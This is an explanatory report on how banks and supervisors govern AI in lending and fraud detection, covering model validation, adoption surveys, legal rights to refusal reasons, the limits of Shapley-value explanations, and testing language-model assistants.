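# Whether banks can scale AI while keeping it understandable, controllable and effectively supervised

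## What are banks doing with AI, and what makes it hard to keep in check?

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether borrowers will repay, detect fraudulent payments, answer customers, read contracts and write software. Some of these systems are statistical models of a kind banks have used for decades. Others produce text or code, and a growing number carry out tasks in other software.

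Banks hold the public's deposits and lend most of that money on, so a bad model can hurt people who never dealt with it. Public authorities therefore inspect banks far more closely than they inspect most companies. A bank that wants to use a lot of AI needs staff who understand the systems well enough to act on the output, and it must be able to limit or stop any system. The authorities must be able to examine how the bank uses AI and have mistakes corrected. People disagree about whether banks and authorities can still do these things as AI spreads through a bank.

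### Supervisors and the three lines of defence

Supervisors are the authorities that inspect banks and can order changes. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, about 110 of them. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks.

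A supervisor assesses a bank's risks and enforces the rules, but does not run the bank or approve its loans. The ECB's account of its supervisory work in 2025 ranges from licensing and "fit and proper" checks, which test whether a bank's directors are suitable, to enforcement and sanctions. The ECB also scores each bank's risks every year in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, and the results help shape its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025). It can also make requests at short notice. In 2026 it asked every bank it supervises for an action plan on the risks created by the most advanced AI models, chiefly that they make security flaws in IT systems quicker and cheaper to find and exploit. The plans were due by the end of October, and the ECB is now checking them for weaknesses, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a note to the euro-area finance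 ministers.

No supervisor has the staff to check every decision, so banks do most of the checking themselves, usually through "three lines of defence". The first line is the business that takes the risk, which for personal loans means the lending unit and whoever builds its models. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two did their work.

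The reason for this is mostly incentives. A lending unit earns more when it lends more, so someone who gains nothing from the loan should have the right to refuse it. But a person who did not build a model also knows it less well. The second line can challenge only what it can access and understand, and much of the trouble with AI starts there. Pedro Machado, who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, described a related weakness in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), saying that supervisors keep meeting banks where IT, data scientists, business lines and control staff are each responsible for part of an AI system but nobody is clearly accountable for all of it.

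### One credit model, from inventory to monitoring

Model risk management means listing, testing, approving and monitoring models so that their errors do not cause losses or harm. For example, suppose a bank makes one-year personal loans of €10,000 and wants a model to estimate each applicant's probability of default, the chance that the borrower stops paying within the year.

The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, owner, data and a risk tier that determines how strict the later checks will be. A model that is not listed will not go through any of the later steps.

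The developers then fit a model to the records of past loans. A common choice is gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about things such as income, debts and missed payments), each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. For a new applicant, the model estimates the probability of default, *p*. Say the bank earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on one that defaults. Its expected profit is 600(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is about 9.1%. So the bank sets its cut-off at 9% and declines anyone above it.

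Next, people who did not build the model validate it. They run it on loans that the developers held back and check whether it ranks borrowers correctly and whether its default probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default. About 100 should default, and if defaults are independent, chance would move that count by only ten or so in either direction. If 140 default, the model underestimates the risk. The error matters most near the cut-off. An applicant with a score of 8% looks worth €72 in expected profit, but if the true risk is 40% higher, at 11.2%, the bank should expect to lose about €139. Validators also look beyond the numbers, checking for example whether the old loans resemble the new applicants, or whether a harmless-looking variable stands in for ethnicity. They may approve the model on conditions, for instance that a person decides on all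 the larger loans.

After launch, the bank monitors the model for drift, a fall in accuracy as the world or the data change. If the model predicts default within a year, the bank may need up to a year to see whether a prediction was right. Until then, staff can only watch for indirect signs of drift, such as a shift in applicants' incomes. If the model needs refitting, the new version goes back to validation.

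The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) presents anonymised answers from 13 banks that took part in workshops on AI in credit scoring and fraud detection between May and August 2025. The banks were building inventories of their AI systems and a standard process for deploying new ones. Experts reviewed the models' parameters during development and testing, and staff monitored performance afterwards. None of the banks let models keep learning after deployment, because they wanted them to stay stable and auditable. A model that keeps changing soon differs from the version that validators approved. However, few banks had automated validation tools or an explicit fallback procedure for when the AI failed.

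### Predictive models, generative AI and agents

The credit model above is a predictive model, which means it turns data into a score or an estimate. It can be wrong, unfair or out of date, but the bank can measure its errors by comparing its estimates with whether borrowers eventually repay.

Generative AI produces text, code or other content. The systems that matter most to banks are large language models, which generate text from patterns in enormous bodies of writing. In the lending example, such a model might summarise an applicant's bank statements or draft the refusal letter. It might also invent a fact, leave out an important transaction or reveal confidential data. These errors are much harder to count, because many different summaries of the same statements would be acceptable and no event a year later shows that one of them was bad. The bank also usually did not build the underlying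 model. Machado noted that generative systems often come from a few large suppliers, run on rented cloud computers and use general-purpose models that are not fully transparent to their users.

An agent is an AI system, typically built around a language model, that plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with some freedom over how. Given the same loan application, an agent could ask the applicant for a missing payslip, correct the record, run the credit model and release the money. A wrong estimate does no damage until someone acts on it, but an agent's mistake may already have changed the bank's records or sent a payment, and its next steps may build on that mistake. Agents are also harder to validate, because each step can look acceptable by itself even when the bank would never have allowed the whole sequence.

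### How much AI banks use

Nearly every large bank in the euro area now uses AI. In February 2026, Machado said more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision used it. By November, the ECB put the share at more than 90%, with 85% using generative AI.

A bank counts as a user in such figures whether it runs one chatbot or 400 models, so they don't show how many banks use AI for a particular task. Ten of the 13 workshop banks used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB noted that these ten were about 67% of all the large banks that had reported such systems in live use. That implies a total of only about 15 banks. For fraud detection, ten banks made up about 26%, which implies a total of about 38. At the time, then, perhaps one large euro-area bank in seven was using AI to decide or advise on loans, and most of the adoption behind the headline number was for other uses.

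The UK has more detailed figures. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms every two years or so since 2019, and they published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. The third edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents. Both surveys cover insurers, investment firms, payment companies and others as well as banks. In 2024, 50 respondents were UK banks and 18 were international banks.

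| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Generative share | 17% of AI uses (foundation models) | 56% of AI systems (generative AI) |
| Share of AI in operations and IT | 22% | about 31% |
| AI from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the systems that firms rate highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of cloud providers named | 79% of cloud and computing relationships |
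| Widest autonomy | 2% of AI uses | 2% of firms |

Several of these rows compare slightly different things. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, are not quite the same category as generative AI. The 2% in the last row is a share of AI uses in one year and a share of firms in the other, so it doesn't show that nothing changed. The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison. Even so, the jump from 17% to 56% is too large for definitions alone to explain. In two years, generative AI seems to have grown from a minor part of the AI these firms run to the larger part.

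Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one type. According to DIGIT's account of the results, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two of the 105 firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

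How well firms understand their own AI systems is less clear. In 2024, 34% of firms using or planning to use AI told the Bank of England that they had a "complete understanding" of the technology, while 46% reported only a partial one, mostly because of third-party models. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the 2026 results from a Financial Times report. In those results, 24% of firms said that they knew their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The 34% and 24% figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier question covered all AI and the later one only third-party systems. The 81% figure is more troubling, because firms are supposed to check these systems themselves.

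All these answers are the firms' own accounts, and taking part was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while the survey was open. Firms with an AI programme may well be more likely to respond. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the detailed questions had an agent, the share with agents among all respondents would be 43% instead of 80%. The headline figure for AI adoption also depends on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which just 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, at a time when the Bank of England's latest figure was 75%. The most likely reason for the gap is firm size, since large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in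 Financial Services Report* (2026) puts adoption at 81% of surveyed financial firms, but its 628 respondents included 203 young technology firms and only 149 established financial institutions, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. It is safe to say that nearly all large banks use AI, but not that nearly all financial firms do.

### Four meanings of "scale"

Scaling AI in a bank can mean at least four different things, and a bank can do one without the others.

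The most obvious is **more uses**. In 2024 the median firm in the Bank of England's survey had nine uses of AI and expected 21 within three years; the medians for large UK banks and large international banks were already 39 and 49. Each use needs its own inventory entry, validation and monitoring, while the number of people able to do that work grows slowly. There is a hint of the strain in the 2026 survey. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed it had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests of whether systems leak data. A policy takes about as much work to write for 400 systems as for one, while the work of monitoring grows with each system.

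AI can also move into **uses nearer the core of the bank**, where errors do more damage and switching a system off stops work that customers depend on. In 2024 firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality, meaning that they had little effect on the firm's finances or decisions, and 16% as high. Machado said that AI has since spread from specialist modelling teams into banks' daily operations, with generative AI used in IT work, legal analysis and customer service. Some of these uses are closer to the core than they sound. For example, a fault in AI-written code for the payments system could stop everybody's payments, even though the tool that wrote it makes no decisions about customers.

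Firms are also giving AI **more freedom to act**, though they are still cautious where money moves. In the 2026 survey, 16% used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments, but no more than 9% used or expected to use them within a year for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself. The low figure for broad autonomy is somewhat too reassuring, because nearly half the firms already had agents acting within predefined rules, and how much freedom those agents have depends on how tight the rules are. More freedom leaves less time for anyone to object before an action takes effect. It may also create risks that no single bank can see. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous systems could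 amplify market swings and shortages of cash, and it examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Finally, a bank can scale AI by **relying more on outside suppliers**. The second line may then be unable to examine a model at all unless the contract allows it. More than half of the systems that UK firms call highly material now come from outside, so reliance on suppliers is growing alongside the move towards the core.

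Extending an in-house fraud model from card payments to transfers mainly adds a use, while an agent that runs on a supplier's language model and releases payments grows in all four ways at once. The authorities' concerns are similar to these four kinds of growth. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) lists the subjects that the AI Consortium, a forum of UK authorities and firms, is considering: dependence on a few model suppliers, unusual cases in high-stakes work such as credit and trading, the difficulty of explaining generative AI, contagion between markets, and agents.

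Each of these kinds of growth may make it harder for a bank and its supervisor to understand, access and challenge a system. That claim needs testing, because growth may also make monitoring easier. Some of the workshop banks had a central team that supplied each model with a standard monitoring dashboard, and at a bank like that, later models may be easier to monitor than the first.

### The case that banks are ready

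Machado reported that many banks in the ECB's workshops considered themselves well equipped to gain from AI and to manage its risks prudently, because they were building on existing governance, skill in risk modelling and long experience of validation and monitoring. Machado called that experience "a real asset". Few industries have had a public authority inspect their models for decades. Some of the experience is with machine learning. Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025) quotes an industry representative whose firm began using machine-learning models against fraud in 2010 and had scaled them up by 2014.

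The argument is good for predictive models, and the workshops mostly support it. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks relied mainly on models built from decision trees and used neural networks (layered models whose inner workings are harder to read) chiefly against fraud. Most had developed their models in house, and most used explainability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. People generally stayed involved. Investigators followed up alerts from fraud models, and staff used credit models to inform their decisions, except on some small retail loans that the bank approved automatically.

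But no bank in the workshops used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. So the banks' confidence comes from using well-understood techniques on tasks where outcomes eventually show whether a decision was right, while the growth in the UK figures is in generative systems and systems from outside suppliers. Machado argued along these lines in reply to the banks, saying that AI brings changes in kind and that extending existing frameworks to cover more systems will not deal with them.

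Even in familiar uses of AI, banks' record is mixed. About half of the 13 banks had a dedicated AI policy or committee, and the ECB remarked that nobody had yet measured whether such arrangements work. A few banks did not fully understand how some of their models reached results, and the banks did not agree on what "explainability" means. Singh and colleagues caution that a sample of 13 is too small to show much about the whole sector. The banks also already used AI for the tasks in question and were describing themselves to their own supervisor, so the picture is probably flattering. Banks come out worse in the ECB's own assessments. Its latest annual review found deficiencies in cyber security and IT at 92% of them, as reported by Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. That review did not test AI controls, but AI runs on the same IT, and a bank with weak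 access controls will have trouble restricting what an AI agent can reach.

There is also some evidence that banks' long experience of validating models slows their use of AI. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers the Bank of England's meetings with firms in late 2025, cautious second-line staff and traditional validation methods were delaying deployment, which led to calls for supervisors to update their expectations on testing. The delays could be a good sign, because they show that the second line has some power over launches. But firms in London wanted to revise the same validation tradition that euro-area banks cite as proof that they are ready for AI.

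## Can a bank explain the decisions of a credit or fraud model?

Explainability is how far a bank can state the reasons for a system's output in a form that a given person can use. The banks in the ECB's workshops defined it differently, probably because people want explanations for different purposes.

### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant because the credit model puts the risk of default above the 9% cut-off. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are correct and what would change the decision. A loan officer who can overrule the model needs to know what the score already takes into account. For example, if another bank's mistake caused the applicant to miss a payment, the officer needs to know whether that missed payment led to the refusal.

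Other people have little interest in this one applicant. Validators want to know what drives the estimates across all applicants, and whether those patterns make sense. Internal auditors need records good enough to repeat the validators' work and check the result. Board members don't need the formulas, but they are accountable for the model's use, so they need to know where it is unreliable and how much the bank could lose. Supervisors may ask for any of this, and must also check that the model works as the bank describes.

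*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, calls an explanation of one output "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". It separates explainability, which concerns why a model produced an output, from interpretability, which concerns how the model's inner workings led to that output. The US standards body NIST uses these two terms the other way round.

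Explanations of a fraud model's decisions have a different audience. An investigator who receives an alert about a card payment needs to see quickly what looked odd, such as a new phone or an unusual country. The customer mostly wants the payment released. The bank also has reason to tell the customer little, because a full explanation would show fraudsters which patterns to avoid.

### What a refused applicant can demand

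In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a consumer to notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give its reasons or tell the consumer of their right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, according to the rule's text as quoted on BankersOnline.

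The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, explains it in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must name the principal reasons, though giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness seems unclear. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

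The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same requirement, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Regulation B still requires specific reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect in July 2026. None concerns reasons for refusal, but one ends the regulation's recognition of disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. That weakens one federal incentive for banks to find out whether a model's inputs stand in for ethnicity or sex.

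Colorado is going further than the federal rule. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let people correct mistakes. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A list of the data helps applicants whose files contain errors much more than it helps those whose files are correct.

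The leading EU case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the refusal followed an automated assessment by a credit reference agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what that means in practice.

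In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but the company might, for example, explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

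The GDPR right applies only to "solely" automated decisions, but having an employee sign off each refusal may not exempt a bank. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts an earlier judgment, from December 2023, in which the same court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review.

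Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include those used for credit assessment, and the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out fraud detection, so if a fraud model blocks a customer's payment, the customer has no such right under Article 86 and would have to rely on the GDPR.

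So the same letter could be adequate in Ohio and unlawful in Austria. "Length of residence" names a factor, as Regulation B requires, but it doesn't explain how the bank used the applicant's data, and it gives them little basis for contesting the decision.

### Shapley values, and how the main reason can change

A lender that uses a simple points-based scorecard can read the reasons for a decision directly from the scorecard. If its model combines hundreds of decision trees, it needs a method for working out how much each input contributed to an estimate. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Software called SHAP applies them to models, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing the Bank of England's 2024 survey, note that it is among the explanation methods UK financial firms use most.

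Let *N* be the set of *n* inputs. For any subset *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in *S* are fixed at the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in some comparison group. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*. In words, add the applicant's facts one at a time in every possible order, note how far the estimate moves when fact *i* arrives, and take the average.

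Suppose a model uses only two facts. It estimates a default risk of 4% for an applicant with neither problem, 14% with high debt only, 12% with a missed payment only and 34% with both. Half of all applicants have high debt and a tenth have missed a payment, independently of each other. Now take an applicant with both problems. The averages depend on the comparison group:

| Facts fixed at the applicant's values | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who have neither problem |
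|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 4% |
| High debt | 16% | 14% |
| Missed payment | 23% | 12% |
| Both | 34% | 34% |

When the comparison is with all applicants, adding the debt first raises the estimate from 10.4% to 16%, or 5.6 points, and adding it after the missed payment raises it from 23% to 34%, or 11 points. The debt's contribution is the average of the two, 8.3 points. The same calculation for the missed payment gives 12.6 and 18 points, an average of 15.3. The two contributions add up to 23.6 points, the full gap between this applicant and the average one, and the missed payment is the main reason for it.

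Compared with applicants who have neither problem, the debt contributes 10 points if added first and 22 if added second, an average of 16. The missed payment contributes 14. The debt is now the main reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same. High debt looks minor in the first comparison because half of all applicants also have it.

Both comparisons have official backing in the US. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender can pick reasons by comparing the applicant with everybody who applied, or with those whose scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. With a cut-off of 9%, only applicants with neither problem pass in this example, so the two permitted methods correspond to the two columns and give different main reasons. The commentary describes scoring systems in which each factor has its own score, so the match is by analogy. A letter based on two inputs would list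 both, but if there are 50 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of group can decide which ones the applicant sees. The comparison with successful applicants seems better for a refusal letter, since the applicant is asking why they were not among them.

Neither version includes the most useful advice, which is that this applicant would get the loan only if both problems were gone. Paying off the debt lowers the estimate to 12%, and having the missed payment drop off the record lowers it to 14%, but the bank would still refuse after either change alone. A counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would reverse the decision, would show this, and it is close to what the EU court suggested. However, a model with many inputs usually has many such changes, so somebody has to choose which to mention, and some of them, like undoing a missed payment, are beyond the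 applicant's power.

### Explanations that mislead

Shapley values always add up to the right total, which can make them look more objective than they are. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that this guarantee holds only relative to an assumption built into the comparison. That assumption is usually that inputs vary independently, which they rarely do in loan data.

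The explanation can depend partly on how the model treats people who do not exist. If everyone with a missed payment in the example also had high debt, the estimate for "missed payment only" would describe nobody, but the formula would still use it. Raising that estimate from 12% to 30% would not change any real applicant's score. But measured against a baseline of applicants with neither problem, the debt's contribution would fall from 16 points to 7 and the missed payment's would rise from 14 to 23.

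A dishonest developer could exploit this. If the model relied on postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, the developer could adjust its output for impossible applicants until postcode dropped down the list, without changing any real decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2022 showing that people can manipulate models to produce misleading explanations, and that the explanations are ambiguous enough for this to matter whenever the two sides have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do. The lender doesn't even need to change the model, because it can try several comparison groups and keep the one that produces the best-sounding reasons.

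People who use explanation methods honestly can also reach wrong conclusions. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), who review models at the Bank of England, tested four popular methods in *Explainability in machine learning*. They created two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, so that they knew exactly how much each input influenced the outcome. The inputs were independent in one data set and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit data. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network, used each method to rank the inputs by importance, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

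Every method came close to the true ranking when the inputs were independent. When they were correlated, the typical rank agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and in some runs it was negative. Inputs among the three most important often fell far down the list or out of the top ten, while irrelevant inputs rose into the top ten.

The result is worrying because the data came from a very simple relationship, a weighted sum plus noise. But Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with that relationship, and a fitted model may use the inputs differently. If loan size and monthly repayment move together, a model can use either, so an explanation that names the "wrong" one may still describe the model accurately. That explanation would fail a validator who wants to know what causes default, but it might be the correct answer for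 an applicant who wants to know why this model refused them. The experiment also tested rankings for whole models, so it doesn't show how often an individual refusal letter would be wrong.

One remedy is to group related inputs and report them as a single reason, such as "existing debts". Cickovic and Serafino recommend this but note that forming sensible groups can be a research project in itself. Some versions of SHAP account for correlation, but they need either the joint distribution of all the inputs or a map of what causes what, and few banks have either.

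Even when these methods work perfectly, they cannot answer some questions. In 2019, women seemed to be getting lower Apple Card limits than men with similar finances, although sex was not an input. A method that divides a score among the inputs cannot attribute any of it to something that isn't an input. SmarterArticles also describes 2026 work by three researchers in Germany who found that the most popular methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. That is a problem for the EU court's standard, which is meant to let people challenge decisions, because a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad decision may not show them that it is bad. A legal scholar in Poland has called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", but that is too harsh for counterfactuals, which at least give an applicant something they can check.

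### Models simple enough to read

A bank can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give two examples, a single decision tree and a generalised additive model. With the decision tree, the explanation is the applicant's path through the tree. The additive model gives each input, such as debt, its own curve and adds up the results, so a chart can show the contribution of debt, which does not depend on anything else about the applicant.

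Simple models can be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. In the two-fact example, an additive model cannot reproduce the jump to 34%, because high debt and a missed payment together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The best additive fit (by least squares) would estimate 3.4% for neither problem, 14.6% for high debt, 17.4% for a missed payment and 28.6% for both, which is off by up to 5.4 percentage points. With a cut-off of 9%, the bank would still accept and refuse exactly the same people as with the original model. With a cut-off of 15%, it would wrongly refuse everyone with only a missed payment, who make up one applicant in 20. A decision tree with two questions would match the original model exactly and still be easy to read.

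So the cost of using a simpler model depends on where the errors fall, and a bank can estimate it in euros. Suppose a complex model would result in one fewer default per 1,000 loans than a readable one, with the same number of approvals. On the loan terms used earlier, each default avoided saves €6,600. A bank making 50,000 such loans a year, worth €500 million in total, would avoid 50 defaults and save €330,000. It would have to weigh that saving against the extra work of validating and explaining the complex model. If the difference were ten defaults per 1,000 loans, the saving would be €3.3 million, and the case for the complex model would be much stronger.

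It remains unsettled how much better complex models usually perform than explainable ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues generally treat complex models as performing better but being harder to explain. However, they also cite a 2023 report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, according to which complex models are not always more accurate. They also mention 2025 work by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues, who propose constraining a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. For example, a constraint might ensure that, other things equal, higher debt never lowers the estimated risk.

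Banks in the ECB's workshops reported that AI had made their credit scoring more accurate and reduced defaults, but Singh and colleagues found that they still struggled to put a financial figure on the benefits. Without that figure, a bank can't say how much money it would lose by using a simpler model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could make developers justify a complex model by testing it against simpler challengers in a variety of scenarios. That seems a modest requirement, and it would produce the missing numbers.

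Readability also has limits. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a decision tree with 200 branches is interpretable mainly in principle. A model can also be accurate and readable but still break the law, for example by openly using information it shouldn't. For this sort of reason, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that a two-way trade-off between accuracy and explainability is too simple for finance, and that compliance should be a third element.

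### Does control require explanation?

Machado made the strongest claim for explainability, that a bank "cannot truly control" a model if it cannot explain, in terms that are meaningful for decisions, why the model behaves as it does. Machado's speech cites the Financial Stability Institute's paper at this point, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who wrote that paper, would allow some complex models that fall short of explainability standards if the models perform much better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards.

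A bank can control a model without knowing how it works, so the claim is wrong if taken literally. The bank can cap the size of the loans the model may approve, move the cut-off or go back to last year's scorecard. It can also judge the model by its results. If borrowers with an estimated default risk of 5% keep defaulting at a rate of 5% in every region and income band, the bank has good grounds for relying on the model, even if no one can explain it.

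There is some evidence that lenders can make models fairer by testing alternatives, a job people often assign to explanation. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the US non-profit FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to evaluate lending-model diagnostic tools from seven companies and several open-source projects. A short paper from the same research, with the same title, reports that automated tools that search through alternative models for less discriminatory ones can improve measures of fairness. A lender using such a tool compares the results of whole models, so it does not first have to work out which input is causing the discrimination.

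But results after launch leave large gaps. The worst is among the applicants the bank turns down, and it owes those applicants reasons. In the two-fact example, the bank lends only to applicants with an estimated risk of 4%. It can't find out whether the estimates of 12%, 14% and 34% were right unless it deliberately lends to some applicants with those scores, or can buy data on how they fared with other lenders.

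Outcome data can also miss faults that affect small groups. The 2,000 borrowers in the earlier validation example were enough to show that a 5% default estimate was too low. If the same fault affected only 100 of them, such as those paid daily, the bank would expect five defaults and get about seven, but chance alone can move that number by two in either direction. The bank would need roughly 475 such borrowers, and up to a year's wait, before the excess reached two standard deviations. A validator who examined how the model treats irregular income might find the fault before launch.

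Once a model fails a test, somebody has to fix it. An excess of defaults shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a broken data feed, a recession or a group of borrowers the developers had never seen, and each calls for a different repair. Without some account of the model's behaviour, the bank can only switch it off or refit it without knowing whether that will solve the problem. Machado's claim is most convincing here. Switching a model off is a crude control, and a bank that depends on the model for most of its lending won't want to do it often.

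The kind of explanation matters, however. If attribution methods can miss a model's most important inputs, a dashboard of SHAP values may make the bank feel in control without giving it much control. Cickovic and Serafino suggest testing how outputs respond to structured "what if" changes. A validator might raise everyone's debt by 10%, or turn monthly wages into daily ones, and see whose estimates move and by how much. These tests don't require outcomes, so they also work for refused applicants and small groups. The bank still needs repayment records to check whether the estimates are correct. With both the tests and the records, it would meet a sensible reading of Machado's standard, even if it couldn't trace a single score through 500 trees.

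Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow exceptions only where the shortfall in explainability is limited, and would make them harder to get for riskier uses. The bank should test often whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, and outsiders might do so too. It should also monitor outputs continuously and have circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where a failure could seriously hurt customers or the bank, the bank should be ready to stop using the model quickly. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for some kinds of risk, or setting a stricter floor under its results.

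Fraud detection fits these terms better than lending does. An investigator can often find out whether a blocked payment was genuine by calling the customer, so the bank can check its refusals as well as its approvals within days. A wrongly blocked payment can usually go through afterwards. This makes it easier to accept the neural networks that banks use mainly against fraud. In lending, the bank waits up to a year for results and gets none for the applicants it refused, yet it must still give those applicants reasons. A supervisor cannot waive their rights, even if it relaxes its own expectations about explainability.

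## Can a bank know how a language model will behave?

A bank that only partly understands its credit model can still compare the model's estimates with actual repayments and test how changing one input affects them. Both are much harder with a large language model. Suppose the bank that makes the €10,000 loans also runs a chat assistant, built on a supplier's language model, which answers borrowers' questions about fees, missed payments and early repayment. The assistant handles a million conversations a year, and the bank wants to know how often it will tell a borrower something false.

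### Why the methods for credit models don't carry over

The credit model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, which a validator can divide among the inputs using a method such as Shapley values. For the assistant, which responds to whatever a borrower types with a paragraph, software can estimate how much each word of the question raised the probability of each word of the answer. But a validator who learns that "late" made "unfortunately" more likely still doesn't know whether the assistant describes late fees correctly.

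A language model's answers also vary, because it usually picks each word partly by chance. The same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. If the model gets a question wrong once in 20 tries, a validator who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and would have to ask it 59 times for a 95% chance of catching it. Some suppliers let the bank reduce the randomness, but a small change in wording can still change the answer, and borrowers word their questions in many different ways.

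As with summaries of bank statements, validators have no single correct reply to compare the model's reply with, and they can't use a later default to identify a bad one. A bad reply may never be discovered, because the borrower believes it.

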